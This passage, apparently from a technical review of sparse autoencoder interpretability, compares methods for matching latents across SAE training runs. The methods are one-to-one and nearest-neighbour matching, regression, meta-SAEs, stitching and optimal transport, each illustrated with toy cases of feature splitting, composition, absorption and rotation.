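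The two studies also trained different SAEs. Song and colleagues used half as many latents, took activations from a different place in the network, and chose the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC for each design. The narrower dictionary and the choice of setting should both raise agreement, but training on 500 million tokens rather than 8 billion should lower it. With so many differences, we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the scores and how much from the SAEs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* avoids this problem by reporting the mean maximum cosine, the share above 0.7 and the strict shared fraction for the same runs.

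The studies also disagree about SAE designs, and the choice of score may not fully explain why. Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found that standard L1 SAEs scored far below TopK, at 0.47 on Pythia and 0.57 on Gemma. Many latents in the L1 SAEs on Pythia were dead or rarely active, which lowered the mean score. A design's ranking could therefore depend partly on how well its training prevents dead latents.

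A cutoff of 0.7 also gives no credit to a pair with a cosine of 0.69. Song and colleagues had a language model rate from 1 to 10 how similar the explanations of matched latents were. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, so low cosines usually go with different descriptions. But the model gave a 9 to one pair in the lower group, two latents for the word "yellow", which the cutoff would reject. A mean cosine gives that pair partial credit, but it does the same for unrelated latents. To show how much of the mean is due to chance, *PhysSAE* (2026) also reports the mean cosine for two random dictionaries.

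### The same partner at a low similarity

Paulo and Belrose require both an agreed partner and high cosines. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much results on these two conditions can differ. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. One design they used on Gemma-2-2B was BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch, not the number on each input.

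With 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 66.6% of the BatchTopK latents, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. The average decoder cosine between matched latents was 0.454. With 50 million tokens, the matchings agreed for 83.5% of latents, and 28.9% met both criteria. The gap between these two percentages was smaller for ReLU SAEs, at 76.2% and 28.4% with 5 million tokens, and 85.3% and 47.3% with 50 million.

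The two matchings can agree on a poor partner because the Hungarian algorithm maximizes total similarity, however low the individual similarities are. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, a pair has a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, but one latent's explanation is about medical topics and the other's is about mathematical expressions and code. Initialization may also contribute to the agreement. Two of their three example pairs have the same latent number in both runs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same starting weights.

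Their reconstruction results are another reason not to infer shared latents from similar behaviour. The SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, even though most of their BatchTopK latents failed the test.

### The four cases

Applying the Hungarian algorithm to the decoder cosines of the four small cases gives these results:

| Case | Mean matched cosine | Run A's latents at 0.7 or more | Run B's latents at 0.7 or more |
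|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SPLIT | 0.94 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| COMPOSITION | 0.71 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 9 |
| ABSORPTION | 0.85 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| ROTATION | 0.50 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In SPLIT, the punctuation latent is equally close to the comma and full-stop latents, so the algorithm pairs it with one of them arbitrarily and leaves the other unmatched. The mean is high because it covers only the matched pair. In two full dictionaries of equal width, the leftover latent would have to be paired with an unrelated one, and would look just like a latent for something run A had never learned. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both the comma and full-stop latents with the punctuation latent at 0.94, so the runs seem to agree completely.

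In COMPOSITION, one-to-one matching can pair each of run A's six latents with a different latent in run B. For example, it can pair "red" with "red circle", "green" with "green square", "blue" with "blue triangle", "circle" with "blue circle", "square" with "red square" and "triangle" with "green triangle". Every pair has a cosine of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$. With a cutoff of 0.7, run B seems to contain all of run A's features, although no latent in run B fires on everything red. With a cutoff of 0.71, there are no matches. Activation cosine gives a clearer answer here. Red circles account for a third of the energy of the "red" latent, so that pair scores $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$, as do the other five.

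ABSORPTION passes on both measures. The two "starts with L" latents have a decoder cosine of 1, and the two "lion" latents have one of 0.707. When matched by activation, the "starts with L" latents score $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.89$, because they fire identically on everything except "lion", which accounts for 20% of the energy. The "lion" latents score 1, since they always fire together and in proportion. A cutoff near 0.7 wouldn't detect that run B's "starts with L" latent doesn't fire on "lion". Detecting that requires looking at the inputs on which only one of the two "starts with L" latents fires.

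One-to-one matching finds no shared latents in ROTATION. Every cosine between the runs is 0.5 or −0.5, so no matching can average more than 0.5, and no pair comes near the cutoff. Several matchings reach that average, so the choice of partners is arbitrary. The count of zero is correct, but it does not show that the two sets of directions span the same subspace.

### Hungarian or nearest neighbour

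On real SAEs, the two matching rules give almost the same result. Paulo and Belrose found that the shared fraction hardly changed when they replaced the Hungarian algorithm with nearest neighbours, and Gerasimov and colleagues report an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents that the two rules match. This agreement does not necessarily mean that splits are rare, even though a split is the obvious case in which one-to-one matching fails.

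Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching differ only when latents compete for the same partner. In SPLIT, the punctuation latent gets a partner at a cosine of 0.94 under either rule, so a comparison that starts from run A shows no difference. In a comparison that starts from run B, the leftover latent passes under nearest-neighbour matching and fails under one-to-one matching, but only because the narrow latents are tilted just 20 degrees away from the broad one. At 50 degrees, their cosines with it would be 0.64, and neither rule would count them as matches. Paulo and Belrose's encoder condition could also hide splits. A comma latent has to ignore full stops, so its encoder row may be too different from the punctuation latent's to pass under either rule.

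The close agreement does show that few latents lose a close partner to a competitor. Some do, as Paulo and Belrose found that when a latent has a higher cosine under nearest-neighbour matching, its nearest neighbour already has another partner. The agreement therefore limits how common splits with a small tilt can be, but it puts little limit on wider splits and none on the other patterns. In COMPOSITION and ABSORPTION, every latent of run A has the same cosine with its partner under both rules, so the rules could agree this closely even if both patterns were common.

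## One feature against several: splitting, composition and absorption

When a latent has no good one-to-one match, researchers can compare it with a group of latents in the other run. They should look for different things depending on why the group exists. Splitting mainly makes reconstructions more accurate, while composition and absorption make them sparser.

### Splitting and accuracy

The standard example of splitting is a base64 latent that became three latents in a wider run. Leask and colleagues describe the three as firing on letters, digits and encoded ASCII (ordinary text written in base64). If the network represents these slightly differently, three directions can capture differences that a single direction would miss.

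SPLIT shows the gain from splitting. Suppose the network's vector for a comma is exactly $d_{\text{comma}}$. Run A's only punctuation direction, $u$, is 20 degrees away, so it misses at least $\sin^2 20^\circ\approx0.12$ of the vector's squared length, while run B reconstructs the vector exactly. Run A could match this accuracy by keeping $u$ and adding latents for $v$ and $-v$ (two, because activations cannot be negative). But then every mark would need two active latents with a total activation of $\cos20^\circ+\sin20^\circ\approx1.28$, whereas run B needs one latent with an activation of 1. Run B also uses two dictionary entries instead of three.

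Whether a run has places to spare depends on everything else it has to represent. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats training as an allocation problem. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when $n_i$ latents serve it, training looks for the allocation that solves

$$\min_{n_1,n_2,\dots}\;\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N ,$$

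where $N$ is the width of the dictionary. A common feature whose loss keeps falling with each extra latent can collect many of them while a rare feature still has none. The model assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that different features lie in orthogonal subspaces. The paper concedes that absorption and similar effects break these assumptions, but the model does explain why a wider run can split old features and pick up new ones at the same time.

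### Features with more than one dimension

Some features need more than one direction, however wide the sparse autoencoder is. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives the months of the year as an example. In layer 8 of the language model Mistral-7B, the months form a ring, which takes up two dimensions. Moving an activation vector around the ring changes which months the model predicts.

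Dalili and Mahdavi prove that such a feature has to split if too few latents may fire for it. Suppose the feature's values have length $t$ and fill at least a small patch of directions in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and at most $k$ latents may fire at once, with $k<d$. To reconstruct every value to within an error of $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

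directions, where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the size of the patch. For a ring with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the allowed error doubles this minimum.

If $N$ directions are evenly spaced around the ring, every point is within $180/N$ degrees of the nearest one, so the worst-case error is $\sin(180^\circ/N)$ relative to the point's length. With 12 directions, this error is 26%. Getting it below 10% takes 32 directions, and getting it below 1% takes 315. If two latents may fire together, three directions 120 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly.

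This proof probably explains fewer real splits than it seems to. An SAE with 40 active latents per token can use two for the months, so the limit forces a split only if other features use almost all of the 40. A second result from Dalili and Mahdavi applies more widely, at least to SAEs with an L1 penalty, but does not cover TopK. If a feature's values are spread evenly over all directions in its subspace, and a set of orthogonal directions already spans that subspace, adding one more direction still lowers the loss as long as the penalty isn't too strong. This is because a point halfway between two orthogonal directions requires a total activation of $\sqrt2$ times its length when both latents fire, but only its length when it has its own latent.

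Days of the week seem to behave this way in GPT-2 small. In the discussion under their blog post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday latent at width 768 that becomes separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on at width 49,152. The weekday direction is close to the average of the single-day directions, just as $u$ lies midway between the comma and full-stop directions in SPLIT.

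### Composition, absorption and sparsity

Composition can occur even when it doesn't improve the reconstruction. In COMPOSITION, both runs reconstruct a blue square perfectly, but run A uses two latents with a total activation of 2, and run B uses one with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. An L1 penalty therefore favours run B, even though colour and shape are independent. A latent for Albert Einstein in GPT-2 small is an example from a real model. Leask and colleagues broke it down into parts such as "scientists", "famous people" and "German".

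The saving requires a larger dictionary. Three colours and three shapes take nine combined latents instead of six separate ones, and ten of each would take 100 instead of 20. Composition should therefore be more common in wide dictionaries, and Leask and colleagues found that latents in larger SAEs more often break down into parts.

Absorption also lowers the total activation, but it needs no extra latents. Both runs in ABSORPTION have two latents, and on the word "lion" the total activation again falls from 2 to 1.41. Absorption does require one feature to imply the other, as "lion" implies "starts with L". Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from four features with orthogonal directions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, and changed nothing else. The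 latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two features' directions.

Chanin and colleagues also traced absorption in a real SAE, where the main "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short" but a separate "short" latent does. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to detect a first letter S from the activation vector. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other words, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. Removing the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. When they first removed the probe's direction from that latent, removing the rest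 of it had no significant effect.

When comparing runs, a search by decoder cosine could find the absorbing latent in ABSORPTION, where its cosine with run A's general latent is 0.707. The same search would probably miss the absorbing latent in the "short" case, where the cosine is 0.12 and the latent's direction seems to include many other things.

Absorption was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs, so runs with different settings are likely to have different gaps. Chanin and colleagues point out that their published rates are probably too low, because they count a case only if the main latents don't fire at all and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. This leaves out partial absorption and absorption by several latents together.

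### Predicting one unit from several

The idea of matching a unit to a group of units is older than SAEs. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) trained four image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They compared units (neurons or image channels) by the correlation between their activations over a set of test images. In the first layer, 17% of one network's units had no correlation above 0.5 with any unit in a second network. The share was 92% in the fourth layer and 75% in the fifth.

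Li and colleagues then asked whether several units together could predict a unit's activation when no single unit could. They predicted each unit's activation as a weighted sum of all the units in the same layer of the other network, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero and keeps only the units that help most. This method, called LASSO, kept an average of 4.7 units per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second.

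Those small groups suggest that the networks often divide the same information among a few units. The groups' prediction error was 0.235 in the first layer and 0.392 in the second. Under the heaviest penalties it levelled off near 0.5, which is presumably the score for predicting nothing. If so, the groups removed about half of the error in the first layer but only about a fifth in the second. In the third to fifth layers, predictions were poor even without a penalty, for reasons that Li and colleagues did not fully understand. A failed prediction could therefore mean that the networks had learned different things, or just that the fitting had gone wrong.

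The same regression works for SAEs. Researchers can predict the activation of a latent in one run from the other run's latents and report R², the share of the activation's variation that the prediction accounts for. In SPLIT, the punctuation latent's activation is exactly the sum of the comma latent's and the full-stop latent's, so R² is 1.

The rule from Suvorikova and colleagues gives a quick check for a clean split. The squared activation cosine between a broad latent and a narrow one is the narrow one's share of the broad latent's energy. If the narrow latents never fire together, these shares can be added. In SPLIT they are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1, so the narrow latents account for all of the broad latent's energy. If a third of that energy had no partner in the other run, the sum would be 0.67. Suvorikova and colleagues extend this by assigning fractions of every latent to several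 partners at once.

Chanin and colleagues look for splits with labelled examples instead. They train a classifier to recognize a given first letter from the single most useful latent, then from the best two, and so on. They count a split if adding a latent raises the classifier's F1 (a score that combines missed cases and false alarms) by more than 0.03. Adding the second latent clearly raises F1 for the letter L, whose lowercase and uppercase forms have separate latents. To compare two runs, one could replace the label with whether run A's latent fires.

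### The direction of prediction

COMPOSITION shows that a regression can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. Run A's "blue" latent fires on a blue circle, a blue square or a blue triangle, and run B has one latent for each. Only one of the three can fire at a time, and it does so with strength $\sqrt2$, so

$$z_{\text{blue}}=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\,\bigl(z_{\text{blue circle}}+z_{\text{blue square}}+z_{\text{blue triangle}}\bigr),$$

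which gives an R² of 1.

Now predict "blue square" from "blue" and "square". Let $b$ be 1 for blue shapes and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 for squares and 0 otherwise. Apart from a factor of $\sqrt2$, the activation to predict is the product $bs$. The best weighted sum, including a constant, is

$$\widehat{bs}=\tfrac13\,b+\tfrac13\,s-\tfrac19 .$$

This predicts 5/9 for a blue square, where the correct value is 1. It predicts 2/9 for a blue circle or a red square and −1/9 for a red circle, where the correct value is 0. The variance of $bs$ is 8/81, and the prediction explains half of it, 4/81, so R² is 0.5. Adding run A's other four latents does not improve the prediction, because they add no information about whether the shape is a blue square.

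The regression fails because "blue square" means blue *and* square, while a weighted sum has to give partial credit to everything blue and everything square. Subtracting a threshold fixes this, since $\max(0,\,b+s-1)$ is 1 for blue squares and 0 for all other shapes. Run B's encoder can detect blue squares in the same way. Zhang and colleagues match a concept to the inputs on which *all* the latents in a group fire, so "blue" and "square" together match "blue square" perfectly. The same rule would fail to match "blue" to run B's three blue latents, because they never fire together.

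Here is what regression finds in three of the small cases:

| Case | R² for predicting run A's latents from run B's | R² for predicting run B's latents from run A's |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 1 | at most 0.5 |
| COMPOSITION | 1 | 0.5 |
| ABSORPTION | 1 | 1, with a negative weight |

In SPLIT, run A does not distinguish commas from full stops, so its punctuation latent predicts either narrow latent poorly. In ABSORPTION, run B's "starts with L" activation equals run A's "starts with L" activation minus its "lion" activation. The negative weight on "lion" marks an exception, which a regression that allows only positive weights would miss.

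Someone who ran the regression only from run B to run A would therefore conclude in all three cases that the runs contain the same information, which is true in COMPOSITION and ABSORPTION but not in SPLIT. Running it only from run A to run B would give low scores in both SPLIT and COMPOSITION. They could then think that run B had learned something new in both cases, although in COMPOSITION it has only combined what run A already has.

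### Breaking down directions with meta-SAEs

Researchers can also try to write one latent's decoder direction as a sum of others, without using activations. Leask and colleagues do this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained to reconstruct another SAE's decoder directions. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used an average of four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE.

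The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Four directions picked from 2,304 random ones in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would explain only about 6%, so the latents' directions clearly have parts in common. But nearly half of the variance is unexplained, so the latents are not just sums of four shared parts.

Many of the breakdowns make sense. Besides the parts already mentioned, the Einstein latent's meta-latents include astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. To test the breakdowns systematically, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time on 1,000 latents, against 20% for guessing. The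 four wrong options were random latents, though, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

A meta-SAE can be used to compare two runs if it breaks down the wider run's directions into directions from the narrower run. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE about as wide as the meta-SAE, then retrained the meta-SAE's encoder. It performed only slightly worse, so the wider run's directions are fairly well approximated by sums of the narrower run's directions. Leask and colleagues count this as evidence against a single correct set of units.

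A latent's direction can be a sum of other latents' directions without its activation being a sum of their activations. In COMPOSITION, the direction for "blue square" is exactly the sum of "blue" and "square", divided by $\sqrt2$, yet those two latents predict its activation with an R² of only 0.5. Conversely, the activation of "blue" is exactly a sum over run B's three blue latents, but the average of their directions has a cosine of only 0.87 with the "blue" direction, because it also contains a little circle, square and triangle. Even with negative weights, run B's nine directions can capture at most five sixths of the squared length of the "blue" direction.

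This reversal is not a coincidence. Let $M$ be a table with a row for each latent in run A and a column for each latent in run B. In COMPOSITION, its entries are $1/\sqrt2$ where run B's latent includes that colour or shape and 0 elsewhere. If $z$ lists a run's activations and the columns of $D$ are its decoder directions, then

$$z^A=M z^B \qquad\text{and}\qquad D^B=D^A M .$$

The rows of $M$ build run A's activations from run B's, and the columns build run B's directions from run A's. If the two runs always give the same reconstruction, so that $D^A z^A = D^B z^B$, the relation between activations implies the relation between directions, provided that run B's activations are not redundant. A meta-SAE that breaks run B's directions down into run A's can therefore provide evidence that run A's activations are sums of run B's, but it does not show that run B's activations are sums of run A's.

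### Joining latents into groups

Regression explains one latent at a time, but sometimes several latents in one run correspond to several in the other. Li and colleagues looked for such groups with spectral clustering. They linked units whose activations correlated, both within each network and across the two. The algorithm then divided the units into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. In one group, four units from one network and three from the other all detected green objects.

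SAE stitching groups latents more simply and adds a test. Leask and colleagues applied it to their eight GPT-2 SAEs. For each latent in the wider of two SAEs, they found the highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the narrower one. They called the latent novel if this was below 0.7, and otherwise a reconstruction latent, because it should represent something the narrower SAE already reconstructs.

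They test these labels by adding latents to the narrower SAE and measuring its reconstruction error. A novel latent should lower the error. A reconstruction latent should raise it, because the SAE would then add the same content twice. Bussmann and Leask give the counts for adding each latent of the 1,536-wide SAE to the 768-wide one:

| Type of latent | Lowers the error | Raises the error |
|---|---:|---:|
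| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents at once cut the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure". The closest latent in the narrower SAE fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.35.

By this test, the label "novel" is therefore right nearly every time. That is a little surprising, because a latent that combines three orthogonal features has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ with each of them. This is below the cutoff of 0.7, so the latent would count as novel even if the narrower SAE already had all three features. But adding such a latent would normally raise the error, and only 29 latents did that. The label "reconstruction" is much less reliable, since 32% of those latents lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask call the cutoff somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues had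 to lower it to 0.4 for two SAEs of Gemma-2-2B.

They also applied the cutoff to SAEs of equal width, where 94% of latents had a counterpart. This is far above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the test was more lenient, since it does not compare encoder rows and lets latents share a counterpart. The SAEs also had an L1 penalty, like the more stable ones in Paulo and Belrose's study.

Reconstruction latents cannot simply be added to the narrower SAE, so they have to replace some of its latents. To choose which ones, Leask and colleagues link any two latents from different SAEs whose decoder cosine similarity is above the cutoff. They group all the latents that can be reached from one another along these links, then replace the narrower SAE's latents in the group with the wider SAE's.

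Such swaps almost always reduced the average number of active latents. Most of them also raised the reconstruction error, but the error fell slightly on average across all the swaps, so a minority must have lowered it a lot. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from the 768-wide SAE to one of width 12,288 by first adding novel latents and then swapping groups, with lower error at each stage. A stricter test would score each swap by its effect on the network's output.

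The graph gives mixed results on three of the small cases. It correctly joins the punctuation latent to the comma and full-stop latents in SPLIT, and run A's two latents to run B's two in ABSORPTION. But in COMPOSITION, every latent of run B has a cosine of 0.707 with one colour and one shape, just above the cutoff. The graph therefore links "blue" to "blue square", "blue square" to "square", "square" to "red square" and so on, until all fifteen latents are in one group.

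This group is correct as a swap, because exchanging all six of run A's latents for all nine of run B's leaves every reconstruction unchanged, and no smaller exchange does. But it is almost useless for telling which latent corresponds to which, because it puts "red" and "blue triangle" in the same group. In a real dictionary, a few composites could join whole families of latents this way. Raising the cutoff to 0.71 doesn't help, because it removes all the links at once.

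Lower cutoffs make such chains worse. Two latents in one run that each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same partner can be at right angles to each other. With a cutoff of 0.4, two latents matched to the same partner can have a cosine of −0.68 with each other and still be in the same group.

Li and colleagues had a related problem with some clusters that were much larger than others. They set a maximum size and divided any larger cluster again. In the second layer, this left groups with fewer than six units from each network. The group for red and magenta objects, for example, had three from each. A maximum size keeps groups readable, but in COMPOSITION it would cut links that are all equally strong, so the split would be arbitrary.

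### When a group fits too well

Regression can fail in the opposite way, by finding a match where there is none. If $k$ latents predict an unrelated target on $n$ tokens, and the target's values are random, the expected R² is

$$\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

With 500 latents and 1,000 tokens, this R² is about 0.5, as high as the R² for predicting "blue square" from "blue" and "square". With 999 latents, the fit could be perfect. Decoder directions are even easier to fit, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions usually spans the whole space. Any vector in GPT-2 small is then an exact weighted sum of 768 of the dictionary's directions, if negative weights are allowed.

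One remedy is to limit the size of the group. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, where they match latents of image-model SAEs to attributes that people have marked in photographs, such as a bird's striped belly. They first pick the latent that best matches the attribute, then set aside the images it covers and pick another latent for the rest. They stop after three latents, or sooner if a new one doesn't improve the match. Groups of up to three consistently matched the attributes better than single latents did.

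A limit on group size can also miss real splits. Three latents are just enough to cover "blue" in COMPOSITION, but with a fourth shape they would leave a quarter of the blue inputs unexplained. Even a small group can still match by chance if the search is large enough, and a dictionary of 32,768 latents contains about 6 trillion groups of three.

Testing on held-out data exposes many of these chance matches. Researchers choose the group and fit its weights on one set of documents, then calculate R² on another, where a chance match should not hold up. Rare latents require a lot of text, since one that fires on one token in 100,000 fires only about ten times in a million tokens.

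A shuffled control shows how much of a match could still be due to chance. Shuffling the target's activations across tokens preserves how often and how strongly it fires but destroys any relation to the other run. If the whole search then finds a group with an R² of 0.3, the real match has to score clearly above 0.3. The control has to repeat the search as well as the final fit, because most of the chance agreement comes from having so many groups to choose from. Klotz and colleagues use an untrained SAE for the same purpose. They found that its score rises with dictionary size, and they subtract that score before comparing SAEs of different widths.

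Some matches are statistically real but have nothing to do with meaning, and neither held-out data nor shuffling removes them. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports such matches from a search for broad and narrow latents within single SAEs. A common test counts one latent as a narrower version of another if the second is active almost every time the first fires. By this test, a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as a narrower version of a latent for times and dates, because the time latent fired weakly on political words. Another latent fired on about 20% of all tokens, had no clear meaning, and passed as the broader version of many others. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' decoder directions to align with the narrow concept's direction, which they estimate with a probe. The same precaution makes sense when comparing runs, because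 a latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens could end up in almost any group of matched latents.

Even a group that passes these checks may not respond when the feature changes. Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to change only one attribute, for example by turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off. For TopK SAEs trained on bird images, the matches improved up to a width of 2,048, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller width and then fell sharply.

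## Dividing a feature's weight among several partners: optimal transport

With regression, the same comma latent can help explain ten different latents in the other run. Optimal transport matches all the latents in both runs at once and divides each latent's weight among its partners, so weight assigned to one partner is no longer available for another.

### Moving weight at the lowest cost

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) explains optimal transport with warehouses. Some warehouses hold raw material and others need it, and moving a unit between any two has a known cost. A sender may divide its stock among several receivers, but it must ship everything it has, and each receiver must receive exactly the amount it needs. The task is to find the cheapest set of shipments.

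To compare two runs, treat run A's latents as senders and run B's as receivers. Latent $j$ of run A has weight $a_j$, latent $k$ of run B has weight $b_k$, and the weights in each run add up to 1. The cost $c_{jk}$ is low if the two latents are similar. A transport plan is a table $P$ in which $P_{jk}$ is the weight that goes from $j$ to $k$, and the best plan solves

$$\min_{P\ge 0}\;\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_k P_{jk}=a_j,\quad \sum_j P_{jk}=b_k .$$

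The minimum total cost measures how much the two dictionaries disagree overall, and the table shows which latents correspond. A cosine $s$ gives a cost $c=2(1-s)$, the squared distance between two unit vectors. Activation cosines lie between 0 and 1, so $c$ runs from 0 to 2, but decoder cosines can be negative, so $c$ can reach 4. Halving the total cost and subtracting the result from 1 gives the average cosine.

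### Equal weights

Khosla and Williams designed their soft matching distance for neurons, in artificial networks and in brains. Each of $N_x$ units on one side has weight $1/N_x$, and each of $N_y$ units on the other has weight $1/N_y$. A matching divides each unit's weight among partners on the other side. Each pair adds to a total the squared distance between the two units' responses to the same inputs, times the weight matched between them. The soft matching distance is the square root of the smallest possible total. The two sides can differ in size because a matching can split a unit's weight. With two units against three, for example, it can split a weight of 1/2 into 1/3 for one partner and 1/6 for another.

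Unlike nearest-neighbour scores, this distance is a true metric. It is the same in both directions, and it is zero only if both sides contain the same units in the same proportions, regardless of order. It also obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from X to Y is never more than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. Khosla and Williams show why this matters with three small networks. X and Y have nothing in common, and Z contains all the units of both. Nearest-neighbour matching from X or Y finds a perfect partner in Z for every unit, so Z seems identical to both, even though X and Y are completely different. Soft matching gives Z a similarity of 0.5 with each. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) interprets such a score as the expected correlation between two units drawn as a pair, with the plan giving the probability of each pair.

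Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, apply soft matching to SAE latents from separately trained networks. When two runs have the same width and all latents have equal weight, however, some optimal plan always matches each latent to a single partner. Soft matching then reduces to one-to-one matching, which the Hungarian algorithm already solves.

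### Weights from energy

Equal weights also count a latent that almost never fires as much as one that fires on every comma. Suvorikova and colleagues instead set each latent's weight to its share of the run's total energy:

$$a_j=\frac{\mathbb E[z_j^2]}{\sum_{\ell}\mathbb E[z_\ell^2]} .$$

The costs come from activation cosines. The fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the share of latent $j$'s weight that goes to latent $k$. The total cost is the sum of each latent's weight times its average cost, so researchers can see which latents the disagreement comes from.

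They also add an entropy term to the quantity that the plan minimizes:

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk}+\varepsilon\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}\log\frac{P_{jk}}{a_j b_k} .$$

The second sum is zero if every latent spreads its weight over the whole other dictionary in proportion to the weights there, and it grows as the plan becomes more concentrated. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore spreads the plan out more. The second sum also ensures that there is exactly one best plan, which a simple procedure finds by alternately rescaling the rows and columns until both have the required sums. A larger $\varepsilon$ also makes the plan less sensitive to errors in the costs. If no cost is off by more than $\delta$, at most a share $\delta/\varepsilon$ of the total weight ends up in different cells. With errors of up to 0.01, this limit is 10% of the weight at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but 100% at $\varepsilon=0.01$, which is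 no guarantee.

### The four cases

With energy weights and no entropy term, the four small cases have these total costs:

| Case | Cost from activation cosines (0 to 2) | Cost from decoder cosines (0 to 4) |
|---|---:|---:|
| SPLIT | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| COMPOSITION | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| ABSORPTION | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| ROTATION | not defined for ReLU activations | 1.00 |

In SPLIT, half of the punctuation latent's weight goes to the comma latent and half to the full-stop latent. Suvorikova and colleagues prove more generally that, in an idealized split considered on its own, each narrow latent receives exactly its share of the broad latent's energy. This division is correct, but its transport cost is $2(1-0.71)=0.59$, even though whenever the punctuation latent fires, one of the narrow latents fires just as strongly. The cost compares the broad latent with each narrow one separately, so it doesn't reflect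 that the narrow latents together cover all of the broad latent's activity. It also rises with the number of pieces, to 1.0 for an even four-way split and 1.37 for an even ten-way split. A high total cost can therefore come from many clean splits as well as from features missing from one run.

The fractions in SPLIT are also weaker evidence than they look. Run A has only one latent, so the row and column totals allow only one transport plan. If run B's two latents fired on French and Korean instead, each would still get half of the punctuation latent, and only the transport cost would change, rising from 0.59 to 2.

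ABSORPTION is a better test because its weights allow more than one plan. In run A, the "starts with L" latent has five sixths of the weight and the "lion" latent has one sixth. In run B the shares are two thirds and one third, because the "lion" latent has taken over some of the general latent's energy. The optimal plan sends 80% of the weight of run A's general latent to its counterpart and 20% to run B's "lion" latent. That 20% equals the share of energy that "lion" accounts for, and it produces more than half of the total transport cost. Run B's "lion" latent gets half of its weight from run A's "lion" latent and half from run A's "starts with L" latent. One-to-one matching accepted both pairs and did not reveal this split.

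Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the fraction equals the absorbed share, whatever its size, if the comparison contains only these four latents and $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. The result also depends on using activation cosines. The paper constructs a case with causal similarity in which the later layers respond in opposite ways to the general and the specific direction. If 20% of the general latent's energy is absorbed in this case, the optimal plan sends 25% of the general latent's weight to the absorbing latent and all of the specific latent's weight to the wrong partner.

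COMPOSITION shows why the entropy term is useful. Every latent of run A has a cost of 0.85 with the three combinations that include it and a cost of 2 with the other six. Many plans use only the pairs with cost 0.85, and they all have the same total cost, so without an entropy term the choice between them is arbitrary. One of these plans assigns "blue square" entirely to "blue", and another assigns it entirely to "square". With a small $\varepsilon$, the best plan splits "blue square" evenly between the two. But when $\varepsilon$ is too large, some of a latent's weight goes to the six combinations that don't include it. That share is negligible at $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 4% at 0.3 and 23% at 0.6.

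For ROTATION, the best plan pairs directions with a cosine of 0.5 and has a transport cost of 1. We can't tell from this cost that the two runs span the same subspace. If each of run B's four directions instead had a cosine of 0.5 with one of run A's and otherwise pointed entirely out of run A's subspace, the cost would still be 1, but the two subspaces would have no direction in common.

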